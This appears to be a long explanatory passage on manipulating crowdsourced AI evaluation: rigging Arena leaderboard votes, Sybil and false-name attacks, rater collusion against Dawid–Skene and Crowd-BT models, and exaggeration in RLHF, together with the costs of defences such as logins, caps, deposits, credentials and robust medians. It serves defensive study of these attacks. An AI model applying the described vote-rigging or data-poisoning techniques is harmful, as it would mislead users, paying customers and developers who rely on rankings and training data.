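*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler rule on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. The attacker votes for the target model if it appears, and otherwise for whichever answer is worse. Many models rose two or three places with fewer than 2,000 rigged votes, or 2% of the total, and some rose as many as 15 places with up to 10,000. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

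When the researchers varied the dataset from a quarter of its size to double, the number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, and 2% of that would be 100,000. That is a large extrapolation, but the code and search leaderboards are about the size of the dataset and probably about as exposed. A new model with 1,000 battles is still easy to move on a leaderboard with 5 million votes, because the number of votes needed depends heavily on the model's own record.

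Fleisig and colleagues also found a way to move a ranking with sincere votes. Someone who knows that a model is unusually good at Hungarian can ask everything in Hungarian and vote for the better answer. In their simulation, this raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. As few as 500 such prompts changed some rankings. The attacker doesn't have to recognise which model wrote an answer, and a group of enthusiasts could have the same effect without meaning to cheat.

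They suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, but did not test this. The operator would need to set a minimum group size. Otherwise, a language with only 20 votes would count as much as English, and an attacker could shift the ranking with very few votes.

A developer who can enter models can also raise a target model's rank by adding copies of a well-chosen model, usually one that loses to the target but beats its rivals. Adding ten copies raised some targets by up to 15 places, and the largest gain was 45 places when this was combined with selective prompting. Giving less weight to wins by weak models cut the largest gain from added copies to eight places, although the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Limiting near-identical entries is a simpler precaution.

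### What each defence costs the attacker

Huang et al. add up the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per battle) + (cost of the classifier)

where N is the number of battles and m is the number each account may enter. The brackets around N/m mean rounding up. Without defences, one account is enough and the total is little more than the $440 for the classifier.

**Logins and rate limits.** With a limit of 100 battles per account, taking the fifth-placed model to first would require 2,060 accounts. If login is compulsory, the price of each account depends on the proof of identity the site demands. Huang et al. warn that compulsory login may also change how honest people use the site. The Wikipedia article *Arena (AI platform)* listed registration as optional in 2026, so an attacker may not need accounts at all. Arena has limited votes per internet address, according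 to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), but an attacker can spread votes over many addresses. Rate limits are weaker against someone who votes in every battle. At 100 battles per account, Min and colleagues' 5,000 votes would need only 50 accounts.

**CAPTCHAs** are tests meant to tell people from programs. Arena has used Google's reCAPTCHA, and Huang et al. suggest requiring a test for every vote. Commercial services solve them for a fee, and at an assumed $2 per thousand, 206,000 tests would cost $412. CAPTCHAs stop simple scripts, but they add little to a determined attacker's costs and do not stop a crowd of real people.

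Huang et al. also propose rejecting repeated prompts or giving them less weight, so that an attacker has to train a new classifier for each prompt. At $2.20 per prompt, the 18,000 battles needed to move from fifth place to fourth would cost about $39,600. The true cost is probably much lower, because Min and colleagues' classifier worked on new prompts without retraining. A developer promoting its own model could also log the model's answers and look for matches. TTS Arena, a site that ranks speech generators, is stricter and counts only votes on random prompts that nobody has used before. This stops attackers from choosing revealing or favourable prompts, but it also excludes votes on the questions that visitors most want to ask.

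Huang et al. calculated how probable each voter's choices would be for an ordinary user and flagged the least probable 1%. This test caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking. They then tried publishing slightly altered ratings so that anyone copying them would stand out. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate.

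Min and colleagues found that an attacker could cut detection to 20% by casting about a fifth of the votes normally, while losing less than 15% of the gain. The average user in the historical data cast only 3.5 votes, which is too few for a test of this kind, so an attacker could avoid detection by spreading votes across many accounts, since the test doesn't compare accounts with one another.

One of Min and colleagues' rules discarded a user's next 200 votes after the user made the same choice, or abstained, 100 times in a row. This cut the gain by 80% for an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared and abstained otherwise. An attacker can avoid the rule by voting at random in the other battles.

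**Filtering surprising votes.** Min and colleagues also discarded votes for a model when the existing ratings gave its opponent more than a 70% chance of winning. This cut the gain from 20,000 rigged votes from about ten places to six or seven, but the filter seriously distorts honest data. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter deletes the quarter of honest votes that went the other way, and the new data show the favourite winning every battle. An underrated model would therefore struggle to rise in the ranking.

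TTS Arena combines several of these measures. It scores each vote for risk, using timing, device and network signals, and records high-risk votes without counting them. It also looks for groups of linked accounts and recalculates the ranking without their votes. Attackers get little feedback on which votes counted, but the site has not published how many false votes these methods catch.

The most useful combination of defenses is probably a required login, a modest limit on votes per account, and a delay before new votes count so the operator can check them. None of the studies tested these together. Huang et al. acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could still hire people to vote and escape detection.

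### What Arena has reported and changed

The leaderboard's operators stated in a note in Huang et al.'s January 2025 paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate it. The later studies by Min et al. and Fleisig et al. do not report a real case either. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attacker's votes would look much like anyone else's.

The best-documented case of gaming involved a customised model rather than false votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on LMArena, where it reached second place (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to people (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the battles and changed its rules.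 Limits on voters would not have helped, because the voters were sincere.

LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025. The April 2026 rules commit Arena only to releasing a fraction of its data. Withholding votes makes an outside audit harder but would not stop an attacker who works from the public ratings. The current rules offer some protection against votes cast before a model's release, because the model's score stays preliminary until it has enough new votes.

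Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a larger change in May 2026. The site had begun turning 10% of ordinary chats into battles between two random models, and it now counts those votes. With more honest votes in the ranking, an attacker needs more votes to move it. Arena also found that people in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. It corrected for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. An operator can do this only for a bias it has identified, so it can't correct for a campaign it hasn't detected.

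In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, and nothing connects the change to manipulation, but excluding votes by date would also remove a coordinated flood if its dates were known.

Arena has also started to rely less on votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly by what happens while people use them, including whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. An attacker would have to imitate whole working sessions, which takes more effort than casting votes. But automated agents could do some of that work, and the studies of vote rigging did not test this kind of ranking.

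### Where the votes go next

Rankings influence which models people choose and which companies attract investment. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Since September 2025, it has also sold AI developers and other companies detailed model assessments based on its users' feedback. A flood of votes could therefore mislead paying customers even if it didn't change the public ranking.

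False votes can also reach training data. Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help improve those models, and anyone can download the 100,000 votes that Fleisig and colleagues used. A developer who trains a reward model on rigged votes may teach it to prefer the promoted model's style. Selective prompting can also skew later tests, because developers may reuse the prompts, which would favour models that share the promoted model's strengths.

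Before sharing data, Arena removes details that could identify the voter. Operators who do this should replace each identity with a stable random code, so that recipients can still limit how many votes they accept from one account. They should also tell recipients when they exclude votes, since correcting the public leaderboard does not correct the copies of the data that developers already hold.

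## Limiting what extra accounts can gain

Compulsory logins and caps on votes per account take effect before anyone reads a submission. How well they work depends mostly on how hard or expensive it is to get an extra account. When accounts are free and all count equally, a voting rule can remove the advantage of extra accounts only by ignoring almost all the information in the votes. Operators therefore have to make accounts harder or more expensive to get, restrict who takes part, or limit how far any group can move the result, and most of these choices shut out some honest people.

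### What is impossible when accounts are free

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied how a computer on a network could tell whether two strangers were really separate. One check he considered requires each newcomer to use up resources, for example by solving a computing puzzle. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the checks happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each one and pass as any number of participants.

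In the other kind of check, a newcomer gets in when q existing members vouch for them. If q attackers collude, or fewer attackers have enough computing power to pose as q, they can admit as many false members as they like. Even one weak attacker can gain several identities if honest members check newcomers at different times. If there are 1,000 honest members and ten must vouch for each newcomer, that attacker could gain 100 identities. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible unless everyone has nearly equal resources and all the checks happen at once.

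A company that runs a feedback channel can act as that authority, but it often relies on identity checks by e-mail providers or phone companies. Douceur warned that such reliance is fragile because the other party may change its system for unrelated reasons.

Voting rules face a stricter limit. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter can ever gain by casting extra votes under other names. In 2008 Vincent Conitzer identified every rule that has this property, treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never leaves anyone worse off for voting (restated in Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025, *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*). Each such rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it picks two options at random and chooses the one every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if voters disagree. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name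 Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) points out that if 100 people want A and one wants B, A still wins only half the time.

Suppose options A and B each have one vote, and a second vote for A arrives. It must not help A if the first voter cast it under another name, and it must not hurt A if a new person cast it, because that person would then have done better not to vote. The two ballots look identical, so the extra vote can have no effect. The same is true of every further vote, so a score of 100 to 1 has to produce the same result as 1 to 1, where a rule that treats both options alike can only toss a coin. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also proved that a rule without randomness cannot meet these conditions while treating all options alike, even if voters can cast only exact copies of their real vote.

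Some operators weight accounts by reputation, based on how far other accounts trust them. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in 2005 that this fails if the formula is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of trust and not on which account is which. *Incentives in online systems II* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a version of the result in which no symmetric formula can guarantee that people never improve their rank by creating extra accounts, even if each person can add only one. With unlimited accounts, the guarantee fails because an attacker can build a copy of the whole network, and the copy of the top account will score as highly as the original.

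An asymmetric formula can do better by measuring trust outwards from an account the operator already knows. One such method, max-flow, treats trust like water in pipes of limited width. An attacker's extra accounts sit behind the original one, so none of them can receive more trust than it does. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that the accounts' combined trust can still grow. If the attacker has a score of 1 and opens 50 accounts behind it, each of them may also score 1. A channel that adds up votes weighted by these scores would count all 50, so the operator has to divide the trust among the accounts instead of scoring each one separately.

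### Making extra votes cost something

The voting theorem assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, gave each voter one free vote and charged c for every further one, with c measured as a share of what winning is worth to the voter. For two options that both have votes, with A level or ahead, the most responsive false-name-proof rule is

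P(A wins) = min{1, 1/2 + c(votes for A − votes for B)}

An extra vote raises option A's chance of winning by at most c, the cost of an account divided by the value of winning, so the vote is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.05, a lead of ten votes makes a win certain. If winning is worth $10,000 to someone and an account costs $10, c is 0.001 and a certain win takes a lead of 500 votes. At $0.50 an account, it takes a lead of 10,000. Close results become rarer as the number of voters grows, so this voting rule almost always picks the option that most people want.

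That good result disappears when supporters can share the cost of extra votes, because the rule then has to respond much more weakly. Suppose c is 0.01 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A. As the number of voters grows, the best rule that groups cannot exploit picks the less popular option at least 49% of the time. An organised group is therefore harder to deter than one person with the same stake.

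Few operators would settle a ranking by lottery. Those who use an ordinary count can estimate what the accounts would cost an attacker, as they would for an attack on a leaderboard. An attack that needs 300 votes would cost the following at two assumed prices per account.

| Votes allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.50 each | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | $7.50 | $150 |
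| 5 | 60 | $30 | $600 |
| 1 | 300 | $150 | $3,000 |

If the result is worth $100 to the attacker, a cap of 20 is enough at $10 an account but not at $0.50. Operators can find out what sellers charge for accounts on the operator's service and use that price in this calculation. The price may overstate the attacker's cost per attack, because the attacker can reuse accounts until the operator closes them.

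A cap's time period and topic matter as much as its size. Under a cap of 20 votes a day, one account can still cast 300 votes in 15 days. In the medicine topic discussed earlier, 41 added votes could reverse the majority. With a general cap of 20 votes, an attacker would need three accounts to do this, costing $1.50 at the lower price. If each account could vote only once on that topic, the attacker would need 41 accounts, costing $20.50 at the lower price or $410 at the higher one.

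Caps most restrict honest people who contribute a lot. Most people would never reach a cap of 20, but a pharmacist who rates hundreds of answers about medicines would, and those ratings may be the topic's best protection against flooding. Caps per internet address also affect people who share a connection, such as students at a university. Conitzer and Yokoo note that operators therefore have to set these caps rather high.

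Caps on reports per account can also slow exhaustion, but cheap accounts weaken them. If the desk that can read 20 reports a week limits each account to two a week, an attacker needs 50 accounts to send 100 false reports in that time. At the lower price, those accounts cost $25.

Since one person can pass a CAPTCHA many times, Conitzer tried to design a test that a person could pass only once. The early versions were memory tests, meant to make people who took the test again mix up their two attempts. Conitzer and Yokoo report that, in trials with human subjects, these tests were far too unreliable for practical use.

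### Restricting who takes part

A limit can stop many false accounts and still make the result worse if it also drives away honest users. Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, suggest that operators who cannot prevent false names should first seek a high probability of the correct outcome. In the earlier health chatbot example, 300 of 1,000 users preferred an answer recommending a supplement, and 600 added votes raised its share to 56%. Suppose a strict login halves the added votes to 300 but also drives away 600 of the honest users, in equal proportions from each side. The recommendation would then have 420 of 700 votes, or 60%.

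Invitations avoid some of this loss when the operator needs only a few contributors and knows where to find them, but they exclude newcomers and people outside the operator's circle, who may notice different problems. If members can invite others, one dishonest member can bring in many false accounts. A limit on invitations and a shared cap on everyone who entered through the same member both help.

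Social networks offer a similar check, because an attacker can easily link false accounts to one another but has more trouble getting real people to link to them. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a method that excludes accounts whose only links to trusted members run through a few people. With a threshold of two people, it would exclude any group of accounts that two conspirators could have created. It also excludes real people with few connections. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), other methods that rely on a network's connectivity can fail against attacks at its edges.

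Random sampling is one of the few limits that work against an organised group of real people. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 verified users belong to a campaign. In an open vote capped at 20 votes per user, they can cast 2,000 votes. If the operator instead asks 200 randomly chosen users for one rating each, about two of them will be campaigners. The campaign can still benefit if its members are more likely to reply. If all the campaigners reply but only 10% of other users do, campaigners supply about 9% of the ratings despite being 1% of the users. The defence therefore includes following up with people who don't reply.

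Sampling gives no protection if anyone can add free accounts to the list the operator draws from. It also works much better for ratings than for incident reports, because a random sample will usually miss the few people who saw an accident.

Earned trust gives new accounts little or no influence until they have built up a good record. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, works partly this way, as does HackerOne's Signal threshold for bug reporters. This disadvantages honest newcomers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes work by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showing that this disadvantage is hard to avoid when people can easily replace one pseudonym with another. If newcomers received full trust, anyone with a bad record would start again under a new name. Attackers can still gain influence by behaving well for a while or buying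 old accounts.

The operator can require a refundable deposit with each submission and keep it if the submission proves false. This suits reports better than preference votes, which have no correct answer to check against. About 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were confirmed, so if curl had charged a $20 deposit and kept it whenever a report failed, senders would have lost about $19 per report on average. That would probably have deterred many people who were sending unchecked AI output.

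A deposit does less against a careful attacker. If someone deposits $20 on each of 15 accounts and the operator catches one in ten, the expected loss is $30, or $2 per account. An honest researcher whose reports succeed 80% of the time would lose an average of $4 per report. Operators can reduce this unfairness by keeping deposits only for fabricated reports. Deposits still exclude people who lack the money or a suitable way to pay, and a payment record could expose a whistleblower.

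### Checking that each account is a different person

Asking everyone for official identification would stop most false accounts, but many people would leave. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a way to check only some voters. Suppose A leads B in a two-way vote and B has n votes. The operator asks n + 1 of A's voters for identification. If all of them prove to be different people, A wins. Otherwise, the operator removes the accounts that failed to respond and starts again with the remaining votes.

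Suppose the 600 votes added in the chatbot example came from one seller's false accounts. The recommendation leads by 900 to 700, so the operator checks 701 of its 900 supporters. Only 300 of the 900 are ordinary users, so at least 401 of the accounts checked belong to the seller, who can prove an identity for only one of them. The operator removes at least 400 votes, and the cautious answer moves ahead. But the method assumes that real voters respond. On a site where most people ignore requests to prove their identity, the operator would also remove many honest votes.

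Proof-of-personhood credentials let people show a website that they are real and have not registered before, without giving the site their name. An issuer first checks each person, perhaps with a passport, a biometric scan or a meeting, and gives them one digital credential. The holder can then prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing which one it is. In a common design, the website receives a code that stays the same on every visit but differs from the code other sites receive. The operator can therefore cap each person's votes, and other sites cannot use the code to track that person.

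This would provide the kind of pseudonym Friedman and Resnick called for, one that is free but that its holder cannot replace. Another proposal uses "pseudonym parties", gatherings where people receive a credential in person. If all the gatherings take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which meets Douceur's requirement that the checks happen simultaneously.

Credentials exclude people who lack the right documents, live far from an issuer or refuse a biometric scan. They also fail if holders sell or lend them, if an issuer is corrupt, or if one person can get a credential from each of several issuers. A real person can also give theirs to an automated agent that votes on their behalf. With a limit of one vote per person, 300 votes would require 300 credentials. The cost of an attack would then depend on what holders charged to rent them out, and a campaign with 300 willing supporters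 would pay nothing.

### Limiting how far a group can move the result

When people submit numbers, the choice of average determines how much influence a dishonest group has. Suppose ten people rate the severity of an AI failure from 0 to 100. Eight honest raters give 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 61, 62 and 63. The other two, who make up 20% of the raters, work together and give 0 to make the failure look harmless. The honest raters' mean and median are both 60.5. With the two zeros included, the mean falls to 48.4, but the median falls only to 60. A trimmed mean that leaves out the two highest and two lowest scores is 59.8.

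The breakdown point is the smallest share of entries that can push a result as far as an attacker likes on a scale with no limits. For a mean it is practically zero, because one extreme entry is enough. For a trimmed mean it is roughly the share removed from each end, and for a median it is about half. In the severity example, the median is still 58 when seven zeros join the eight honest scores. With eight zeros it drops to 29, and with nine it is 0. The median is almost useless when accounts are free, because an attacker can open enough of them to form a majority.

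A median also protects much less when honest people disagree. If four honest raters give 20 and four give 80, the median is 50, but adding two ratings of 0 lowers it to 20. When the only possible votes are "better" and "worse", the median is the majority choice, so it offers no more protection than an ordinary preference count.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an influence limiter, which measures how each rating changes a system's prediction of what a user will think of an item. When that user later rates the item, the system checks whether the earlier rating made the prediction more or less accurate. Each account can do only as much harm as its past ratings have done good, plus a small starting allowance. If the operator will accept total damage c from an attacker with up to n accounts, each account's allowance is c/n.

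For example, an operator who accepts 10 units of prediction error and expects at most 1,000 false accounts gives each account an allowance of 0.01. Honest newcomers start with the same allowance, so the system loses some of their information. Resnick and Sami proved that this loss grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c, which is 1,000/10 in this example. Preparing for a million false accounts instead of 1,000 would make the limit on the loss about 2.5 times as large. They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because a well-informed newcomer looks like a lucky guesser until there are many ratings. A system that had to withstand unlimited false accounts would have to discard everything that honest raters contributed.

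To use this method on an AI feedback channel, an operator would need trusted people to rate some of the same items later. The guarantee covers only immediate damage, not effects on later predictions. An attacker can also gain influence by rating ordinary subjects accurately, then use it on the one subject they care about. Operators could reduce this risk by limiting influence separately for each sensitive topic, though new accounts would then have to prove themselves on each one.

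Many reputation systems have no such guarantee. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) observed that they often rely on a secret algorithm, on avoiding high-stakes uses, or on other information to identify malicious users. He proposed a system with a proven guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions.

### Removing the reward for exaggeration in RLHF

A rater with only one account can still gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose a developer scores answers for detail and warmth, and one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's real satisfaction rises from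 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied whether RLHF could be strategyproof, meaning that no rater ever benefits from misreporting their preferences. They showed that one dishonest rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters. By a classic result in voting theory, such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. That rater may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may be almost worthless to everyone.

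Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, with a margin of uncertainty around each estimate. It then takes the median across raters for every feature, such as detail or warmth, and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. The median limits how much one rater can gain by exaggerating a preference. The limit on the remaining gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so 100 times as many comparisons would cut it to a tenth.

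Up to constants and smaller factors, the limit on the loss of average satisfaction is

√(d/k) + κk√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons give little information about the best model's answers. The first part comes from using a median instead of an average, and it falls as more raters join. The second comes from errors in estimating each rater's preferences. Using four times as many raters halves the first part but makes the second four times as large, unless each rater also supplies 16 times as many comparisons. The factor of k remains even when all the raters want the same thing, so the guarantee is weaker than for ordinary averaging in a group with no disagreement to exploit.

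These results are proofs about models whose scores are weighted sums of known features, and they assume the model can combine those features freely. A neural reward model may behave differently. The method also needs many comparisons from each person, which a paid workforce can supply but visitors who vote three or four times cannot. Because it treats every account as a separate rater, someone who controls more than half the accounts can still set the median.

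## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Caps and medians treat careful and careless raters alike. An annotator-reliability model estimates both the correct answers and each rater's accuracy, and gives more accurate raters more influence. These models work well when some raters click at random. But they can do worse than a simple vote when a group agrees on its answers in advance, because they estimate accuracy from agreement between raters.

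### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and a rater picks the correct one with probability a. That rater's vote multiplies the odds on the chosen answer by a/(1 − a). If raters make their mistakes independently, the operator can multiply these factors together, or add their logarithms. The best weight for each vote is therefore

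ln(a/(1 − a))

A rater with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20. Two raters with 70% accuracy have weights of 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so the first rater outweighs them both combined. At 50% accuracy the weight is zero. At 20% it is −1.39, so a vote from this rater counts as evidence for the other answer.

In practice the operator knows neither the raters' accuracies nor the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both at once for medical records, where the patient's true condition may be unavailable. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true label. For a moderator who marks content as harmful or safe, the matrix records separately how often they recognise harmful items and safe ones. An overcautious moderator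 and a lax one can have the same overall accuracy but very different matrices.

The method, called expectation–maximisation, starts from a first guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and alternates two steps. The maximisation step treats the current labels as correct and calculates each rater's confusion matrix. The expectation step uses those matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for each item. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing significantly.

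In this example, five raters have marked eight items as harmful (H) or safe (S).

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | S | H | H | H |
| 2 | H | H | H | S | H | H |
| 3 | H | H | H | H | S | H |
| 4 | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| 5 | S | S | H | S | S | S |
| 6 | S | S | S | H | S | S |
| 7 | S | S | S | S | H | S |
| 8 | H | H | S | S | S | S |

Adding one imaginary answer of each kind to every count keeps anyone from scoring 0% or 100% on so little data. Rater A marked all four majority-harmful items as harmful, which gives 5/6, or 83%. A marked three of the four majority-safe items as safe, which gives 4/6, or 67%. B has the same record. C, D and E each agreed with the majority on three of the four items in each group, so they score 67% on both.

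Now take item 8, which A and B called harmful and the others called safe. If it is harmful, the probability of those five answers is

5/6 × 5/6 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.0257

and if it is safe, the probability is

1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.0329

Half the items are harmful on the first guess, so the two labels start with equal probability, and the probability that item 8 is harmful is 0.0257/(0.0257 + 0.0329), or 44%. In the next round, the item counts as 44% of a harmful item and 56% of a safe one. C, D and E now look less reliable, and the probability rises to 65%, then to 76% in the third round. The method now favors the harmful label, against a three-to-two majority, because the two dissenters had better records on the other items.

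Raters A and B gave identical answers to all eight items. This agreement raises the model's estimates of both raters' accuracy, but the estimates would be the same if B had copied A.

Software for these calculations is easy to find, and Toloka's *DawidSkene* documents one version. The operator still has to decide how much detail the data can support. With L possible answers, a full confusion matrix requires estimating L(L − 1) numbers per rater, or 20 for a five-point scale. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that this often leads to overfitting on small datasets, meaning that the model fits chance patterns in the data. The simpler one-coin model gives each rater a single accuracy, but most visitors to a voting site provide too little data to estimate even that.

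The final probabilities are worth keeping. When the aim is representative data, *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) recommends drawing labels in proportion to their probability instead of always choosing the most likely one. About 24 of 100 items like item 8 would then be labeled "safe", and a model trained on them would not learn to be overconfident.

### Difficult items and pairwise preferences

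Dawid and Skene's model does not distinguish a rater who gets easy items right from one who gets hard items right. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added item difficulty in a model called GLAD. It sets the log-odds that rater i labels item j correctly to α_i β_j, where α_i is the rater's ability and 1/β_j is the item's difficulty. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 62% of the time when β is 0.25. A rater with negative ability tends to give the opposite of the true label.

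In a simulation with fifty raters and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD mislabelled 4.5%, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but with that many good raters a majority vote would almost never be wrong, so the ratio was probably the other way round. In a test with real people, 20 raters judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment or were social. GLAD's labels matched those of two experts for 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote. When Whitehill and colleagues added artificial raters who usually gave the opposite of the true label, GLAD detected this and reversed their answers.

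For preference data, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built rater reliability into the Bradley–Terry model. In their version, Crowd-BT, rater k agrees with the true preference with probability η_k. If the ordinary formula gives answer A a probability p of beating answer B, then

P(rater k prefers A) = η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)

When p is 90%, a rater with η = 0.8 chooses A 74% of the time. A rater with η = 0.5 chooses at random, so their votes have no effect on the scores. A rater with η = 0 chooses A 10% of the time, and the model counts each of their votes as a vote for the other answer.

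This formula predicts the same votes if every score changes sign and every η becomes 1 − η. So it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether most raters are honest and a few are lying or the reverse, and the result depends on where the calculation starts. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with η = 1 for everyone, which assumes that most raters are good. If the operator doubts that, they suggest starting from each rater's score on a few gold questions.

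Research from 2025 and 2026 tests these models in settings closer to RLHF, though much of it doesn't use real people's ratings of AI answers. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) multiply the gap between two scores by each rater's competence, a number between −1 and 1. On about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces looked older, their model put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, against 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry model. The gain was tiny partly because the dataset's makers had already removed raters who failed gold questions. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT did best, with 70.02% against 68.04% for the plain model.

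The reliability models showed their benefit when Shejole and colleagues added fake raters who chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen or inverted the true order. Their rankings held up well even when fakes made up 44.4% of the raters, while the plain model's rankings got much worse. In simulations without hostile raters, however, the plain model did better when comparisons were scarce. Adding reliability weights to a topic with few ratings may therefore reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

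*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used pairs from public preference datasets, but in several cases existing reward models supplied the preferences. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of a preference rater's effort. In one, the rater is either fully committed or choosing at random. The other is a Bradley–Terry model with a commitment level for each rater, from 0 for random choices to 1 for ideal ones. Both models account for laziness but not deliberate lying. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits a Bradley–Terry model to real clinicians' judgements on mental-health questions, with separate parameters for each clinician. None of these papers tests a coordinated campaign against a working RLHF pipeline.

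### What happens when raters collude

If three honest raters are each right 80% of the time and four colluders always give the same wrong answer, the colluders win every majority vote, so the model's first guess is wrong on every item. Judging raters against that guess, the model estimates the colluders to be near-perfect and puts each honest rater's accuracy at about 20%, because honest raters match the guess only when they make a mistake.

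The honest raters now have negative weights, so a correct vote from one of them raises the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. If the model puts the colluders' accuracy at 99% and all three honest raters vote correctly, the log-odds in favour of the wrong answer are 4 × 4.60 + 3 × 1.39, or about 22.5, which is almost certainty. With a plain count, the operator would have seen four votes against three and at least known that the raters disagreed.

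The colluders don't need a majority either. Suppose there are five honest raters and still four colluders. The colluders win whenever at least one honest rater makes a mistake, which happens on 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of items. Each colluder therefore agrees with the majority vote on 67% of items, and each honest rater on only 53%. The colluders' combined weight is then 2.87 and the honest raters' is 0.55, so the colluders win every item in the next round. Weighting by estimated reliability has raised the error rate from 67% under majority vote to 100%.

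Coordinated raters violate the independence assumption in Dawid and Skene's model. As Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) explain in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, the model assumes that once the true label is fixed, one rater's errors reveal nothing about another's. Under that assumption, four people who keep agreeing must be good at the task, since independent mistakes would sometimes have made them disagree. The model cannot represent four people following one instruction, so it counts a single decision as four pieces of evidence.

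In a simulation with 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs, *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) found that the two best probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool. A simpler weighted vote became worse than an unweighted one at about 30%. Adding saboteurs also made the probabilistic methods' results vary much more from run to run, so one good test result is weak evidence of how they would perform in the next attack.

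### Raters who lie only occasionally

An attacker can also earn a high weight by answering most questions honestly. Suppose a rater answers 190 ordinary questions, getting 180 right, and lies about ten questions on the medicine topic. The rater's overall accuracy is 180/200, or 90%, which gives a weight of 2.20. Two such raters have a combined weight of 4.39, so they outweigh three honest raters at 80%, whose combined weight is 4.16. Collusion on a few items therefore works with far fewer accounts than collusion on everything, though each account must first answer many ordinary questions accurately.

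*Attack under Disguise* (2018) presents an attack designed against Dawid and Skene's model, in which malicious raters choose the answers that do the most damage while still looking reliable. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* (Tahmasebian et al.) includes this kind of disguise among the attacks an operator should test for.

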